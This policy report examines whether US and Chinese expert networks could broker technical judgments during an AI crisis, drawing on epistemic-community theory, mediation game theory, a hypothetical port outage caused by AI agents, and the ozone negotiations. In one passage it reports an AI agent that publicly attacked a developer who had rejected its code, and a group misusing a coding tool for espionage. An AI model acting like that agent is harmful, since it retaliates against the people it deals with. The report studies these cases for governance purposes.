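# Technical expert networks as brokers in a US-China AI crisis

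## What are expert networks, and what could they broker between Washington and Beijing?

Expert networks are groups of specialists in different institutions or countries who exchange technical findings and whom governments consult. Atmospheric chemists, seismologists and epidemiologists have formed such networks, and governments that distrusted one another have had to decide how far to rely on what these specialists agreed. The United States and China now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). If an AI system did serious harm across a border, the two governments might have only hours to work out what had happened. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Somebody would still have to judge whether a message sent through the channel is true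 and what follows from it. Specialists whom both governments trust might do that, acting as brokers who carry a technical judgment between the two governments and vouch for it to each.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a narrower term for a network whose members agree on more than the facts. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common:

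- **Values.** They hold the same principles, which give them a reason to act.
- **Causal beliefs.** They share an account of what produces the problem, and so of which measures would relieve it.
- **Tests of validity.** They agree among themselves on how to weigh evidence and when to accept a finding.
- **A policy aim.** They turn their skills to the same set of practical problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

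A group of Chinese and American AI researchers would fit the definition if they all wanted to keep AI systems under human control, agreed on how systems escape that control, accepted the same experiments as proof, and pressed for the same safeguards.

Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups involved in policy. Members of an interest group also share values and want something from government, but they need not agree on what causes what. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. In one of his examples, the management of whaling, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental lobby did not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, similarly argues that experts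 lose their authority with the officials they hope to persuade if their policy goals come from anything other than their knowledge.

A profession such as economics differs from an epistemic community because its members share methods and a good deal of causal theory but no common political purpose. A subgroup such as the Keynesians may have one, and Haas allowed that they could count as an epistemic community within the profession. He thought government bureaus work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may take jobs in a bureau and use its leverage, but he expected their beliefs to guide them more than their positions do.

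That is a demanding expectation, because specialists have employers, careers and nationalities. Haas conceded that a common faith in scientific method does not protect scientists from institutional pressure or political temptation. He also did not promise that an epistemic community would be right. It supplies consensus, but two sets of experts can agree on a mistake.

The members don't have to be scientists either. Cross criticizes two decades of research for focusing too narrowly on scientists and economists, and argues that any profession with a strong enough claim to expertise could qualify. In an AI emergency, members might include security engineers and the company staff who investigate misuse. Some of them would form an expert network without being an epistemic community. Two engineers tracing the same intrusion can agree on how to read a server log even if they agree on nothing else,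 and for some purposes that may be enough.

### Official and unofficial talks

Experts from rival countries meet in several formats, which diplomats sort into tracks. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reserves the term Track 1 for talks between governments. The US and Chinese governments first held such talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. In a US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019, think-tank researchers and retired officials talked with serving officials and officers. Track 2 talks involve only private experts. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites as an example the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from both countries.

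Only Track 1 talks can commit a government. The other formats allow more candour. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out that officials in Track 1.5 talks take part unofficially, so they can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas. Private experts can keep talking when officials have stopped. USIP's advisers add that both formats work best with some connection to formal policy, which in practice means participants brief their governments afterwards.

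People do not fit these labels neatly. According to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Track 2 participants range from people with no ties to official life to people very close to their governments, and even include officials acting in a private capacity. A broker with direct access to a minister can deliver a judgment quickly, but the other side will wonder whether that judgment is the expert's own or the government's.

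### Incidents and crises

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm has to occur. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near misses. The broader definition suits relations between rivals, because a government that finds foreign software in its power grid before it causes a blackout is unlikely to treat the matter as closed. An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

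Most incidents never reach a foreign ministry. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), a database of international crises, counts a foreign policy crisis only when a state's highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Because all three criteria are perceptions, an outage that costs little can become a crisis while a costlier one does not, depending on what leaders believe about its cause.

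In this report, an AI crisis is an AI incident that leads one government to consider coercive action against another under time pressure. It can fall somewhat short of the third condition, since governments also coerce each other with sanctions and cyberattacks. Other writers use the phrase more loosely. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, would treat financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures as an AI crisis even if no government suspected another.

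In a hypothetical case, software agents disable part of the control system at a Chinese port. These agents are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. They run on an American company's model. Nobody in Beijing knows who launched them, and the leadership must decide within hours whether this was an attack.

### What a broker can do

Experts could help in this case by establishing facts, explaining causes and consequences, or proposing a response that both sides can accept. Each task requires a different kind of trust.

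Establishing facts means finding out which commands reached the control system, which accounts sent them, which model produced them and whether the agents are still running. The port's engineers hold part of the record, and the American company and its customer hold the rest. Sidhu and colleagues explain that investigators reconstructing such an event need to know how users interacted with the system, what its agents did and whether anyone changed the agents' task or permissions. Somebody has to compare the Chinese and American records, and each government has to believe that the other's record is genuine.

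Explaining causes and consequences takes more interpretation. Experts might have to judge whether a shipping firm's agents strayed from an ordinary task or somebody steered them to the port, and whether the same agents could turn up at the next harbour tomorrow. Haas had this kind of knowledge in mind when he wrote that policymakers facing uncertainty want an account of how a process works and what an action is likely to cause, rather than raw data or a guess.

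Haas explicitly excluded guesses about other parties' intentions from this kind of knowledge. That is a problem in the case of the port, because whether the outage was an attack depends on what somebody intended. Attribution covers which system acted, who ran it and whether anyone meant the result. Logs can show which system acted and may show who ran it, but they are only indirect evidence of intention.

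Some specialists deal with this by setting intention aside. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) left intention out of their criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response, partly because responders can rarely determine it in the first stage. They cite the International Health Regulations, under which an outbreak triggers an alert whether it is natural or deliberate. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh likewise want a US-China channel to carry technical facts and others to handle attribution.

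This is sensible for anyone deciding whether to raise an alarm, but it is much less help to a government that is deciding whether to retaliate and cannot put the question off. Experts can still change how likely each explanation seems. If the records show a shipping firm's agents trying one route after another to finish a routine booking, an American attack becomes a less likely explanation, though a sceptic in Beijing could reply that a competent attacker would have staged the same records.

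The experts could go further and propose a response, for example that the company suspend the accounts and preserve its records, that Beijing delay any retaliation for three days, and that specialists from both countries examine the logs together. Haas thought epistemic communities could narrow the options in this way and identify points for negotiation, while politicians made the choice. But a proposal requires concessions, and here the company would give up some control over its records and Beijing would give up time. A government that dislikes the terms may start to doubt the experts' facts too, so there is a case for having different people establish the facts and suggest the terms.

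### How an AI crisis differs from the classic cases

Much of what scholars know about experts as brokers comes from cases involving the ozone layer, nuclear testing and disease outbreaks. Brokering in an AI crisis would be harder in at least three ways.

Private companies hold most of the evidence. Scientists could measure ozone or record the tremor from an underground explosion with their own instruments, but no outsider can collect an AI company's logs that way. Gomez and colleagues found that, for most types of incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs, and they also have the least institutional incentive to report them. The company behind the port agents would be both the best witness and a suspect. Beijing might have little more than the port's own records as independent evidence, meaning data it can collect or check without relying on the company or government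 it suspects.

Two real incidents in Gomez and colleagues' study show what this means for attribution. In the first, a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic itself detected and disrupted the campaign. The case shows that where a model was made is a poor guide to the nationality of its user. In the second, an AI agent publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its code, and both the person running the agent and the underlying model remained unidentified.

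Company monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The company might first learn of the port outage from the news.

Events would also move faster than existing reporting deadlines. The European Union's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 might not cover the port outage at all, because it mostly applies to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues put the catastrophic threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property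 damage. The company might not have to tell California about an outage that injured nobody and cost a few hundred million dollars, even if it brought two nuclear powers into confrontation.

Speed is a difficulty for the experts too, because an AI broker would have to be someone both governments already knew. According to Haas, national communities of experts become transnational through conferences, journals and joint research. This takes years, so it has to begin before the port goes down. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance that arises from a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions and expertise.

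Finally, the two governments are rivals over AI itself, as they were not over the ozone layer. Both treat AI as a source of national power, and both, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, seek to control the critical inputs for developing it. This rivalry has already distorted expert contact. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recounts that at Geneva the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

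Rivalry may also give each side good reason to withhold the evidence most likely to calm a crisis. To show that its model malfunctioned, the American company might have to reveal to Beijing how the model works and where its safeguards fail. Singer favours talks but would still bar each side from explaining how it tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data. Chinese officials would face the same problem over the port, since a full account of the outage would expose the weaknesses of its control system.

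Experts could still act as brokers. Governments have acted on the shared findings of experts, sometimes against the wishes of powerful industries, but they have also ignored experts who turned out to be right. So the question is when a judgment shared by experts on both sides changes what a government does.

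## Why would rival governments act on what experts agree?

Haas assumes that governments pursue wealth and power but also want to reduce uncertainty. In his account, a government that cannot predict what will happen next does not know which course serves it best, so people who can explain the problem gain a say in what the government takes its interests to be.

### From a shock to a policy

Officials often seek expert help only after a crisis or a failed policy, because they handle most problems by routine and do not always notice how little they understand. The port outage would be that kind of crisis, since Beijing may have procedures for a typhoon or a strike but none for stray software agents.

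Leaders then become unsure what their interests are. They struggle to identify allies or to judge which strategy will keep them in power, and their established procedures may stop working. Haas, following the political scientist Alexander George, defines uncertainty as lacking either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge needed to predict what different actions would do. Beijing would lack both. It would not know who launched the agents, and it might not know whether blocking the company's servers would stop the agents or only destroy the evidence.

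So leaders ask experts for advice. Experts can explain causes and consequences, trace links to other problems, help a government work out its interests, and draft policy. The claim about interests is the boldest, because many theories of international relations assume that states already know their interests. Suppose Beijing first sees the outage as a test of its resolve, but its engineers then find the same agents running out of control in American ports. That discovery would give Beijing a new interest in a joint clean-up.

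Experts gain influence by narrowing the options, even though politicians make the choice. Leaders tend to settle for a policy that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, so they may never return to an option that experts have ruled out on technical grounds.

Expert advice lasts if institutions adopt it. Members of the expert community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, and write their assumptions into the procedures there. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) concludes that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help create.

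This account only partly fits a crisis that lasts hours, because the shock it describes opens a period of policymaking that can run for years. But Haas cites research on emergencies which found that heads of state who had to decide quickly about matters of survival took in new information in small steps at best, and held on to simplified pictures of the world. Ideas that experts had introduced beforehand would probably count for more on the night of the outage than anything they first explained that night.

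Agreement among experts does not always favour cooperation. Talks on international commodity agreements collapsed when new knowledge produced a consensus that the parties had no joint gains to make. Chinese and American engineers could likewise agree that the port outage was an attack, which could make cooperation harder.

### What leaders want from advice

Scholars disagree about why leaders turn to experts after a shock, and Haas describes two explanations. The first, from the study of organizations, is that leaders want information and defer to whoever can supply credible technical advice. The second, from the study of politics, is that leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing goals and helps them win supporters. In that case, experts work out the details of a chosen policy and take some of the blame if it fails. Leaders may also ask for statistics on a problem to justify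 putting it off until someone else has to deal with it.

He allows for cases between the two. Leaders who cannot tell what would help them politically may sincerely defer to experts, and experts whom a government hires for political cover sometimes steer it towards goals it never intended.

The two readings make different predictions only when a government doesn't welcome the experts' finding. If Beijing already wanted to avoid a confrontation, a joint report that the outage was an accident would end the matter under either reading. But if its leaders had already gone on television to blame the outage on an American attack, the political reading suggests that they would look for other experts.

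A government that wanted experts to support its position could probably find some. In *Epistemic Communities*, a review of the field, Dunlop (2011) describes her studies of growth hormones for livestock and of rbST, a biotech product that raises milk yields. Expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and their interpretations served to justify different policies. Both groups had the expertise that the theory of epistemic communities requires, but neither brought the governments to agreement.

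Dunlop distinguishes expert groups that form on their own in the research world from those that decision-makers select, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. A selected group may still influence how a government carries out its decision, because the government has settled only the goal. For instance, Beijing might have decided to respond but still want advice on which servers to block.

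She also lists five ways in which leaders might learn from experts:

- They update their beliefs as evidence comes in.
- They come to share the experts' norms.
- They calculate what they will gain from listening.
- They borrow the experts' authority to make a decision look legitimate.
- They follow advice out of habit, because they stopped questioning its source long ago.

A single relationship can move through several of these routes. In the hormone case, European Commission officials acted on calculation at first and later absorbed some of their experts' outlook. Habit would be the fastest route in an emergency, but she expects it to thrive where there is no uncertainty and the political stakes are low or hidden. A crisis between two nuclear powers over a disabled port does not fit those conditions.

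### The conditions for influence

Cross compiles two decades of findings on when experts persuade governments. Experts are more persuasive when there is uncertainty, particularly over an issue that is new, complex or politically prominent, and when leaders are unhappy with past policy. It helps if the experts can reach all the top decision-makers, try to shape the first terms of the debate rather than the final decision, and work on technical detail rather than broad political beliefs. They also do better when their competitors are divided or unsure of their aims, and when their own policy aim fits the norms of existing institutions. Experts also have more influence on subjects with respected quantitative data, especially those that concern natural systems rather than social ones.

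The port case meets some of these conditions. Beijing would be uncertain, and server logs are quantitative data. Access is harder, since an American engineer can reach the Chinese leadership only through Chinese colleagues. The debate and the decision would fall within the same few hours, so the experts would have little time to shape the debate before leaders decided. They would also compete with the security services, whose job is to suspect an attack and who may be quite sure of their own aims.

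Cross doubts that uncertainty is the main reason governments act on expert advice. She argues that uncertainty is normal in international affairs, so it cannot explain much by itself. A crisis makes governments more likely to consult experts, but it does not necessarily make the experts more likely to succeed. They may need to have established their credibility beforehand.

Her own hypothesis is that a more cohesive community has more influence. She proposes to measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and how much of a common culture they have. She sets no minimum for any of these, so a community can be weak on one and strong on the others. She thinks small informal meetings matter because people who know each other well can overcome a disagreement about substance and then present a shared position.

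Her evidence comes from the European Union. Member states' ambassadors in Brussels work under instructions from their capitals, yet they usually try to persuade their own governments to accept common action instead of bargaining hard for a national position. When senior military officers receive instructions that would break a consensus, they often skip the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out. This shows that cohesion can survive pressure from home. But these officials serve allied governments and return to a standing institution the following week. A Chinese engineer who defied instructions during a confrontation with Washington would have neither protection.

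### Objections and replies

Critics mostly accept that experts sometimes matter, but dispute how often. Haas himself reports that earlier studies of American policy found that scientists had little influence and soon lost it, and that governments protected their autonomy on technical questions about as strongly as on security. According to Cross, David Toke and Ronald Krebs argue that the theory assumes experts have access to power. Krebs concedes that experts might dominate decisions about the effects of pollution or the details of using military force, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues of foreign policy from experts.

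Cross replies that many experts already work inside government, where access is not a problem, and that committees convened by officials can begin to act independently of them. This answers the point about access better than the point about subject matter, because officials may still ask an expert inside government only about the logs.

Toke adds that governments may be better than outside experts at steering through a crisis. She accepts that parts of government may be better at crafting policy, and replies only that officials can still draw on experts. Her answer seems right for the port, because engineers who can reconstruct an intrusion have no special knowledge of how to signal restraint to Washington.

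Krebs has more serious doubts about motive, asking whether experts are serving their own careers or reflecting the culture and strategic interests of their countries. Haas accepts that society shapes technical advice but denies that it shapes all advice in the same way. His example is C. Everett Koop, a US Surgeon General who opposed abortion on personal grounds but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical ones. The case shows that an expert can keep personal views out of technical advice under political pressure, but not how many would.

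Survey evidence partly supports Krebs. Dunlop cites a study of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe that found that national context and left-right values were associated with their policy preferences. However, engineers who want different policies can still reach the same findings from a server log.

The negotiation scholar James Sebenius argues that experts bargain like everyone else. They start with a natural coalition of people who share their beliefs, and must make deals with other groups to turn it into a winning one. Dunlop largely agrees, and thinks experts can't feasibly have political power and stay apolitical. But she also notes that an epistemic community's authority rests on its causal beliefs and its tests for whether claims are valid. This suggests that its members can bargain over the length of a pause in sanctions without losing their authority, but would lose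 it if they softened a finding about the logs to win over a ministry.

According to Cross, her own objection is that the original theory never made clear which of the community's four features explains its preferences. The answer matters in practice to a suspicious government. Beijing has good reason to believe two teams that agree because they applied the same tests to the evidence, but much less if they agree because they both want peace.

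The tightest limit on experts' influence comes from G. John Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement between Britain and the United States. It examines the British and American economists with Keynesian views who worked on the negotiations that led to the Bretton Woods agreement. Haas concludes from it that experts could agree only in areas away from active politics, and that power still largely determines how far states follow them. Cross cites the same economists as a community that persuaded its governments. Dunlop describes them as a group that decision-makers assembled to help them move away from unregulated free trade. All three descriptions can be true, since the governments wanted a new settlement and let economists design the parts on which politicians had no fixed view. In an AI crisis, almost everything would be political from the start, except perhaps the reconstruction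 of what the software did.

### How to show that experts changed an outcome

A government that does what a report advised may have intended to do so all along. Haas therefore asks researchers to identify the community's members and use early publications, testimony and speeches to establish what they believed before the policy changed. Researchers should then trace what members did and whom they influenced at different points, name credible outcomes that this influence ruled out, and test other explanations for what the leaders did. He also recommends comparing countries or organizations where the community was active with others where it was not, and comparing the periods before and after.

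Researchers can use counterfactuals to test whether experts influenced a government. They ask what the government would have done without the experts, and look for evidence such as draft orders or what a similar government did without the advice. Dunlop calls the method valuable and underused. She would also count smaller effects as success. Haas's early cases ended in coordinated international policy, the most that experts can achieve, and a study that looks only for that outcome will miss cases in which experts changed leaders' beliefs but not the final decision.

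Few of the 638 works found to cite Haas's 1992 article identify an actual community by its four shared features. Most use "epistemic community" loosely, for any group of experts giving policy advice. Cross complains that most research consists of single case studies, which makes it hard to separate the experts' effect from other causes. The claim that expert communities influence governments has therefore been carefully tested less often than the number of citations suggests.

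In the port case, a historian would want Beijing's internal assessments from before and after the engineers reported. If the leadership had prepared a retaliatory order and withdrew it after reading the engineers' findings, that would be strong evidence of influence. If no order existed, the report may only have given Beijing a public reason for restraint.

### Whom would a government believe?

Beijing still needs a reason to believe the report, so it has to consider what the expert would have said if the truth were different. Game theorists have worked out some of what this implies for mediators.

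*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) models a mediator who tries to persuade one side to make a concession. Two players are dividing something of value. The first is content with the present division and makes an offer, and the second can accept it or fight. The first player does not know how bad a fight would be for the second. The mediator has a clue about this that is right more often than wrong, and can report it honestly or lie. Economists call such a report cheap talk, because the mediator gives up nothing by making it and it matters only if the listener believes it.

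Suppose the mediator's clue suggests that the second player would rather not fight. An honest report leads the first player to offer less, which raises the risk of war because the clue might be wrong. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore has a reason to warn that the second player will fight, whatever the clue suggests. The first player knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who favours the second player has the same incentive, so the first player ignores that mediator's warning too.

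Only a mediator who leans towards the listener can be honest. She doesn't want the listener to concede more than necessary, so she has a reason to admit when the opponent is bluffing. The listener can therefore believe her when she warns that the threat is real. If she leans too far, the listener can no longer rely on her, because she will hide a real danger to prevent any concession.

Kydd illustrates the result with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that the British would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of a Russian government known to favour Serbia, gave Slobodan Milosevic a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milosevic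 accepted NATO's terms. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for weeks, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia had drifted away from Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

The model concerns how willing an opponent is to fight. Applying it to the cause of an outage extends it, but the incentive is similar. If an American scientist with a long record of promoting cooperation with China told Beijing that the port outage was an accident, Beijing would expect him to say so whether or not it was true. Beijing would give more weight to the same claim from a Chinese specialist known for suspecting Washington. This complicates Haas's theory, in which shared values hold an epistemic community together. A well-known commitment to preventing war may bring the experts into contact, but it also gives a government reason to discount their reassurance.

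Favouring one side creates a different problem when experts must convince both. In Kydd (2006), *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, a mediator can build trust between two parties in a single encounter only if the mediator cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it, and does not find conflict too damaging. Mediators who favour either side or want only cooperation are ineffective. The argument assumes that mediators do not value honesty for its own sake and that the parties deal with each other only once, but experts who expect both governments to consult them again have a reputation to protect.

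A trusted broker still needs information to report. Kydd's mediator starts with some information of his own. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) ask what happens if the mediator knows only what the two sides tell him. In their example, country 1 makes a demand, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 1's losses from war would equal 0.1 of the prize's value. Country 2's would equal either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which.

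Suppose country 1 has a 40 percent chance of winning a war and doesn't know whether country 2's costs of fighting are high or low, which are equally likely. It could demand 50 percent of the prize, which country 2 would accept in either case. Or it could demand 90 percent, which country 2 would accept only if its costs were high. If country 2 fought, country 1 could expect 30 percent, after subtracting its own costs. The larger demand therefore yields 60 percent on average, more than the certain 50 percent, so country 1 accepts a 50 percent risk of war.

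Country 2 would like to prevent this by revealing its costs. But if country 1 believed such statements, country 2 would claim low costs even when its costs were high, to keep half the prize instead of a tenth, so country 1 ignores them. A go-between doesn't help, because country 2 has the same reason to mislead her if she will pass the message on, and no reason to confide in her if she won't. Fey and Ramsay prove that in a wide class of crises where either side can always refuse a settlement and fight, a mediator without information of her own can achieve no more than the two sides could by talking directly, whatever her preferences.

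Robert Gates travelled to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis with American intelligence and the results of war games, which he used to argue that neither country would gain from a war. In a reanalysis of data on 688 international disputes, mediators who only passed on information, and had no independent source of it, made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended.

The theorem covers private matters such as resolve or the cost of war. According to the paper, related work on uncertainty about who would win reaches different results. What happened at the port is a more promising subject for a broker than resolve. Washington's intentions are hidden, like country 2's costs in the theorem, so a broker who reports that American officials assured her the port incident was an accident adds nothing to a phone call from those officials. She can add something if she has examined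 the commands and login records herself, because they exist independently of anyone's intentions.

### The port in numbers

Probabilities make these differences visible. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose Beijing initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.5. It will retaliate if the probability of an attack stays above 0.2. That threshold would make sense for a leadership that thought leaving an attack unanswered was four times as bad as retaliating for an accident.

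A team of experts examines the records. If the outage was an accident, the team will say so 90 percent of the time. If it was an attack, the team will still say "accident" 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the attackers staged the logs. Across 200 such outages, 100 of each kind, the team would report 90 of the accidents and 30 of the attacks as accidents. Since 30 of those 120 reports would be wrong, a report of "accident" lowers the probability of an attack from 0.5 to 0.25, but Beijing still retaliates at that probability.

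A second team with the same error rates examines different evidence and makes its errors independently of the first. It agrees with the first team in 81 of the 90 real accidents and 9 of the 30 disguised attacks. Of the 90 cases in which the teams agree, 9 are attacks, so the probability of an attack is 0.10 and Beijing holds back.

| What Beijing hears | Probability of an attack | Does it retaliate? |
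|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.50 | Yes |
| One team says "accident" | 0.25 | Yes |
| A second, independent team agrees | 0.10 | No |
| A second team agrees, using the same supplied data | 0.25 | Yes |
| Only a broker who also says "accident" in 70% of attacks | 0.44 | Yes |

The second team adds nothing if it reads the same company-supplied data in the same way, because it would believe any staged logs that the first team believed. In practice, a second reading might catch a mistake by the first team, so the true figure would lie between 0.25 and 0.10.

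The broker in the last row has Kydd's problem. He is as reliable as the first team when the outage was an accident, but because he wants to avoid a war, he also says "accident" in 70 percent of attacks. His reassurance lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack only from 0.50 to about 0.44. Beijing would need to hear the same from six such brokers, each with independent evidence, for its estimate to fall below 0.2.

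The first team is more persuasive because it is more willing to deliver bad news. If it said "attack", the probability of an attack would rise from 0.50 to about 0.88, and the experts would have helped start a confrontation. Washington might prefer a team less willing to say "attack", but that team would be less useful to it after a real accident.

The outcome also depends on Beijing's initial estimate. If months of tension had led Beijing to put the probability of an attack at 0.7 before anyone looked at the logs, two independent reports of "accident" would lower it to about 0.21. That is just above the threshold, so Beijing would retaliate even though two competent teams had correctly identified the event as an accident.

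These calculations are in tension with Cross's hypothesis about cohesion. Experts who trained together and meet often may reach agreement sooner and present it more convincingly, but if one team agreed out of regard for the other, its signature is weaker evidence. The teams could keep some of the benefits of both cohesion and independence by agreeing on methods in advance, examining separate records, and writing down their findings before comparing them.

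## How did scientists move governments on ozone?

The ozone layer is a band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals destroying it, and they later adopted a near-total ban. Haas used the negotiations as one of his main examples of an epistemic community at work. After 2012, somebody began making one of the banned chemicals again. Foreign scientists traced much of it to two Chinese provinces, and the Chinese government disputed the finding while raiding illegal factories.

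### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and very stable, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs a danger to the ozone layer. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction and is then free to react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

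The paper got little publicity until its authors presented it at a large chemistry conference that September. Consumers and regulators in the United States then acted quickly. According to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, the manufacturer Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays, Oregon banned them, and a national ban followed in 1978, while DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refused to admit there was a problem.

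Most other governments waited, and they had some excuse because the science was uncertain. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, more than most models could include. Forecasts changed sharply as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent in its 1979 report, but only 2 to 4 percent in its 1984 report. By then, the world was producing more CFCs than it had before the American ban.

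In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted it. Governments had signed a convention in Vienna two months earlier, but it committed them only to research and cooperation.

Over the next two years, scientists made a treaty easier to negotiate in two ways. American agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published a joint three-volume assessment, so delegations no longer had to argue from rival national reviews. Then in 1987 UNEP brought modellers together to run the same proposed controls through their different models. Delegates could compare how a freeze or a deep cut would affect the ozone layer, whichever country's model they preferred.

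The Protocol, signed that September, required countries to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it by the end of the century. Nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Research aircraft were still flying into it from Chile, and the scientists announced about two weeks after the signing that chlorine was the cause.

The treaty requires its members to review the controls at least every four years. One panel reports on the state of the atmosphere, and another on which substitutes work and what they cost. The technology panel drew many of its members from companies that used CFCs, so engineers from an electronics firm could tell governments whether circuit boards came out clean without them. In *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) call this approach "start and strengthen" and stress that the panels'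 advice reached governments unedited. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for rich countries up to 1996.

### Science, framing or profit?

Haas argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers affected the timing and strictness of the ozone rules, partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over the channels through which decisions passed. Their most important success was influencing the US government and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

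UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* reproduces Haas's list of the community's members, which includes the scientists Molina, Rowland and Farman but also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. If the chief negotiator was a member, the community's influence on the American position is unsurprising. Haas needs to explain how Benedick came to share the scientists' beliefs and why his superiors let him act on them.

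In *Ozone discourses*, the political scientist Karen Litfin (1994) gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", the people who translate research into terms that policymakers can use. They chose which findings to stress and over what period to count the damage, and they persuaded politicians to think in generations rather than electoral terms. The Antarctic hole fits her account well. No model explained it, so delegates could not base their calculations on it, but it made waiting look reckless. Judged by the official forecasts alone, the problem would have looked less urgent in 1985 than in 1979.

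Other explanations focus on industry. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the problem lent itself to a technological solution, which gave the companies that controlled the technology a central role. DuPont stood to profit from a ban. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division in 1988 on "an opportunity for a billion-pound market" in substitutes.

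DuPont's conduct is the best evidence for choosing between these accounts. The company cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked probable. So the substitutes did not come first. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated Northern Hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The science had changed in those three weeks without any change in the market for substitutes. Still, a company with nothing to sell in place of CFCs might have kept disputing the panel's findings. Litfin compares regulation and substitutes to the chicken and the egg, since each depended on the prospect of the other.

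The European evidence is more mixed. Britain, whose chemical company ICI made CFCs, resisted deep cuts. Haas reports that a small committee of past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council drafted the European position, and that it could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer a member. Britain's departure from the committee was an accident of procedure, but its own scientific review group reported in 1987 and 1988. Margaret Thatcher's government then changed sides, and in March 1989 the twelve European Community countries agreed to ban CFCs.

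The fumigant methyl bromide also destroys ozone, and the same panels assessed it under the same treaty. But American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement, and the US government obtained exemptions for them for years after the 2005 deadline. Scientists could put a chemical on the agenda, but how quickly it was removed depended heavily on who stood to lose, so Haas's account explains the start of the process better than its speed.

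### What brought China in

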